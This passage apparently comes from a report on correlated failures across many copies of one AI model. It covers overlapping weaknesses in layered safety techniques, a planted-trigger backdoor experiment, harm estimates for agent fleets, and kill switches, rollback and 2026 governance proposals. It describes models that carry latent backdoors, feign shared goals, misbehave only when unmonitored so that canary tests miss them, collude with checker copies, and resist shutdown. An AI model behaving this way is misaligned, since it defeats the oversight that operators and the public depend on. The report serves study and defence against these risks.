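The comparison with world leaders is weaker for copies of one model. Leaders have different aims, whereas identical copies in the same situation will tend to make the same choice without communicating. It is uncertain whether future models will seek influence at all, but the first part of Christiano's argument doesn't require that they do, since an ordinary latent fault could also stop every copy at once.

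Christiano also raised a possible drawback of limiting blast radius. If companies become good at stopping small failures, society may never have the medium-sized failure that would persuade it to prepare for a large one.

### Do safety techniques fail together?

AI companies increasingly rely on several layers of protection, hoping that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

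Even a small overlap in the techniques' weaknesses removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose each of ten techniques fails 10% of the time overall. There is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten, and their failures are otherwise independent. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, and an eleventh technique with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

Dung and Mai considered seven techniques for making models safe:

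- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training favors the kinds they rate highly.
- *AI feedback*: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training*: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor.
- *Debate*: two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*: engineers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
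- *Scientist AI*: a proposed system would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger one.

They then asked which of seven conditions could make each technique fail.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| The model generalizes from its safety training in a dangerous way | All except Scientist AI |
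| The model becomes deceptive early in training | All except debate and Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | All except representation engineering and iterated amplification |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behavior elsewhere | The same four |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, iterated amplification; unclear for Scientist AI |
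| Developers are unwilling to accept the cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest methods to use, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend studying whether developers can combine these two methods. In 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained with debate.

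These are reasoned judgments, which Dung and Mai call exploratory. Two techniques that share a weakness could both fail under that condition, but the table doesn't show how often they would. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other safeguards that work after training, which may fail for different reasons.

In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues planted a fault that made a model misbehave only when its prompt contained a specific trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, failed to remove the fault. If a company released such a model, every copy would have the same latent fault.

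### A million agents

Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model as autonomous agents, and each takes ten actions an hour. Then something triggers a latent fault that makes one action in 1,000 harmful. Together the agents take 10 million actions an hour, so 10,000 are harmful. If the company needs 40 minutes to stop the agents, as long as Google took to roll out its red button in June 2025, they will have taken about 6,700 harmful actions.

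| Situation | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Whole fleet, stopped after 1 minute | 170 |
| Whole fleet, stopped after 40 minutes | 6,700 |
| Whole fleet, stopped after 5 days, about as long as OpenAI took to withdraw its GPT-4o update | 1.2 million |
| First 5% of the fleet, stopped after 40 minutes | 330 |
| Whole fleet, stopped after 40 minutes, if only a tenth of agents have the permission that the harmful action requires | 670 |

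The 5% stage limits the harm to about 330 actions only if the trigger appears during that stage. If there is an even chance that it appears later, when the whole fleet is running, the average harm is about 3,500 actions.

The 40 minutes must also cover the time needed to notice the problem. Suppose reviewers check one action in 1,000 and recognize half of the harmful ones they see. On average, the agents will take 2,000 harmful actions before the reviewers catch one. This number is the same for a stage of any size, because when a smaller group takes fewer harmful actions per hour, reviewers also see fewer of them. The whole fleet takes 2,000 harmful actions in 12 minutes, while the 5% stage takes four hours to reach that number.

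If stopping the agents then takes another 40 minutes, the whole fleet takes about 8,700 harmful actions in total and the stage takes about 2,300. Staging therefore cuts the harm to about a quarter, rather than a twentieth. The stage would also have to last about 12 hours after the trigger appears for reviewers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one case. Checking one action in 100 would help more, since it would reduce the first 2,000 harmful actions to 200.

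### Cells and permissions

A company can put its agents into cells with separate passwords, data and permissions, so that an agent working for one hospital can't change another hospital's records. But every cell uses the same model weights, so a fault in the weights is present in all of them. A harmful request from one customer may affect only one cell, but a date or a widely read web page can trigger the fault in every cell.

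Agents might also pass a trigger from one cell to another through emails or shared documents, much as AT&T's switches spread theirs to one another in 1990.

Cells are therefore better at limiting the damage each agent can do than at limiting how many agents misbehave. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, distinguishes agents restricted to predefined tools and workflows from agents that choose and combine tools themselves and keep memories between sessions. It warns that failures are more likely to be subtle or to cascade as agents become able to do more.

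Unlike a kill switch, withholding a permission works before anyone has noticed the fault. A limit on how many files the whole fleet can delete in an hour would too, like the trading limits that Knight Capital lacked. But restricted agents are less useful and may have to wait for a person's approval.

Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that the controls on what a model can access and do must be outside the model, a principle he traces to information security in the 1970s. With the controls there, ordinary software can block a forbidden action even if every copy of the model attempts it. But if all the cells rely on one permission service, a fault in that service can affect them all, as happened with Google's Service Control.

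### Staged release and rollback

Operators can discover some triggers of shared misbehavior early by trying a new system prompt or tool on a few agents before giving it to the rest. But agents get much of their input from customers' files, e-mails and websites, and operators can't test the effect of a news event on a few agents before the others encounter it.

As a precaution, operators could keep a small part of the fleet on the previous model for several months after a release. Engineers could compare the two versions whenever something unusual happened, and they would know that the older one still worked. This costs extra, and it helps only if the older model doesn't have the same fault.

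Rolling back to an earlier model may not remove the flaw. Companies often train successive models on overlapping data with similar methods, so the flaw may go back several versions. Engineers can check this quickly if they know what triggers it. If an older model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 actions when the trigger is present, 3,000 trial actions with the trigger have a 95% chance of revealing the flaw. If engineers don't know the trigger, the older model's good record is weak evidence that it lacks the flaw, because the trigger may never have occurred while that model was in use.

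Restoring an older model also leaves in place whatever the agents have already produced. Their saved memories and the programs they wrote may keep causing trouble, so someone has to find and check them.

### Stopping the agents

Someone must have the authority to use a kill switch. The model's developer could stop every hosted copy but may not know what work depends on them. A business knows what work depends on its own agents, but those are the only ones it can stop. The fleet in the example takes 167 harmful actions for every minute the two spend discussing who should act.

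Operators can avoid some of the delay in deciding whether to stop a fleet by agreeing on a threshold in advance. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions is harmful and each normal action is worth $1. Stopping the fleet gives up 999 normal actions for each harmful one it prevents, so it is worthwhile if the average harmful action costs more than about $1,000. A badly worded email usually costs much less than that, and a deleted customer database usually costs much more.

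Stopping every copy is harder to justify if people urgently need the work. When NATS's flight-plan computers stopped in 2023, staff working by hand could handle only a small fraction of the usual plans. A company that has replaced most of its staff with agents might manage even less. Another developer's model could take over if the company has already tested it on the same tasks, although different models often make the same mistakes. The other developer would also need enough spare computing power to serve many new customers at once.

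Companies also need to test the switch. Cloudflare caused an outage by using one on a type of rule it had never tested the switch with. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. For example, an agent moving customer records might have deleted the old copies before finishing the new ones. The safest design lets the operator stop the agent at any moment without losing data, which usually means keeping the old copies until the task is complete.

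A kill switch becomes less usable as society depends more on the agents, unless something else can do their work. If hospitals, banks and power companies could not operate without the agents, shutting the agents down might do more harm than the fault. Society would then be close to the point that Christiano described.

### Copies that the developer does not control

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model independently. The developer can later publish a corrected version, but can't recall the old one or make people stop using it. Cloud companies could shut down copies on their own machines, but not those on private computers.

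Suppose a tenth of the million agents use downloaded weights and keep running for 30 days after the trigger, while the company stops the rest after 40 minutes. The agents using downloaded weights take 720,000 harmful actions, 120 times as many as the rest.

Published weights help with containment in one way, because the developer can't send a bad update to every copy at once. Operators install new versions at different times, which creates a kind of staged rollout. This doesn't protect against a latent fault in the version they already have.

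### Where AI models differ from ordinary software

Azure's Food Taster is useful because it reacts to a bad configuration much as the process it protects does. A test copy of an AI model has the same weights as the copies in use, but it may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Dung and Mai point to tentative evidence that capable models may pretend to share their developers' goals.

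In the worst case, the trigger for the misbehavior could be a sign that nobody is monitoring the model, or that people can no longer undo what it does. Neither condition would occur during a carefully watched canary release, so the release would have no chance of detecting the fault, however long the bake time. Unlike an ordinary software fault, which might coincide with these conditions by chance, this fault would occur because of them.

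Copies of a model might also pursue the same goal. The example above assumes that the harmful actions are unrelated, so twice as many agents do twice as much harm. If the actions were steps in the same plan, a few thousand could do far more damage than the same number of random mistakes. Copies in different cells could contribute to the plan without communicating. A copy assigned to check another might also let the harmful action through, which is why Dung and Mai include collusion among their conditions. Ordinary mistakes in training, instructions and software can explain the 2025 and 2026 incidents described earlier without a shared goal.

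The third difference is that AI agents may be able to do irreversible harm very quickly. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Ziegler argues that a highly intelligent system with almost any ability to influence the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions, if that were its goal. Ordinary software can also do permanent damage, as Ariane 5's did, but it doesn't search for new ways to do so.

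Suppose each harmful action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 49% after 6,700 harmful actions and about 3% after 330. To keep it below 0.1%, the operator would have to stop the whole fleet after about ten harmful actions. The fleet would take that many in less than four seconds, which is too fast for a person to react, so operators would have to block the most dangerous actions in advance or require approval for each one.

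### Rules and proposals in late 2026

Microsoft opened Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* to public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027. According to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026), the code applies to the models Microsoft develops itself and forbids them to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

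A kill switch is much more dependable if the model doesn't resist it. But Microsoft would have to train the model not to resist, and according to Dung and Mai, six of the seven techniques they analyzed could fail if the model generalizes from its safety training in a dangerous way. If the training failed, it would probably fail in every copy, so controls outside the model are still necessary.

Nadella proposed such controls in October 2026. He advised companies to assume that any model they use is compromised, and to make sure an authorized person can always pause it or shut it down mid-task. He also wants them to keep tamper-proof records of what a model does, and not to depend on one model for any important outcome.

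Nadella doesn't specify who should have the authority to stop a model or how quickly it should stop. His rule about depending on one model would help companies find a substitute, but they would still have to test it under full load. He also calls for prompt disclosure of incidents, including which controls failed. This partly answers Christiano's worry about missing warnings, because other companies could learn from a failure that stayed small.

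These are one company's draft and its chief executive's advice, but the European Union has legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).

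A market restriction would be too slow to serve as a kill switch. Even if officials could issue and enforce one within a day, the agents in the example would already have taken 240,000 harmful actions. The restriction also wouldn't stop copies outside the EU and would be hard to enforce against people who had downloaded the weights. It is better suited to keeping a flawed model off the market until its developer fixes it. The threat of losing that market also gives developers a reason to prepare their own emergency controls.

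Companies have also published plans for problems that appear after release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company looks for new risks, partly by monitoring incidents, and assesses how severe and likely they are. Microsoft handles threats to national security or large-scale public safety under this framework, and other risks under its broader program. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* also lists customer feedback and incident response among the company's ways of finding and ranking risks.

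A later Microsoft report calls for continuous oversight throughout a product's life instead of a single review before release, according to IT Brief UK. The report describes RAMPART, a tool that turns problems found by red teams (testers who imitate attackers) into repeatable tests. In a rollback, engineers could run such a test on older models to find one without the flaw.

Assessing a new risk can take days, which is reasonable if the problem develops slowly. If a fleet of agents were taking 10,000 harmful actions an hour, the company would have to stop the agents first and assess the risk afterwards. Companies could practice shutdowns, as Microsoft does with Azure Front Door. They could shut down part of an agent fleet on an ordinary day, time how long it takes, and check whether staff or another model can keep the essential work going.
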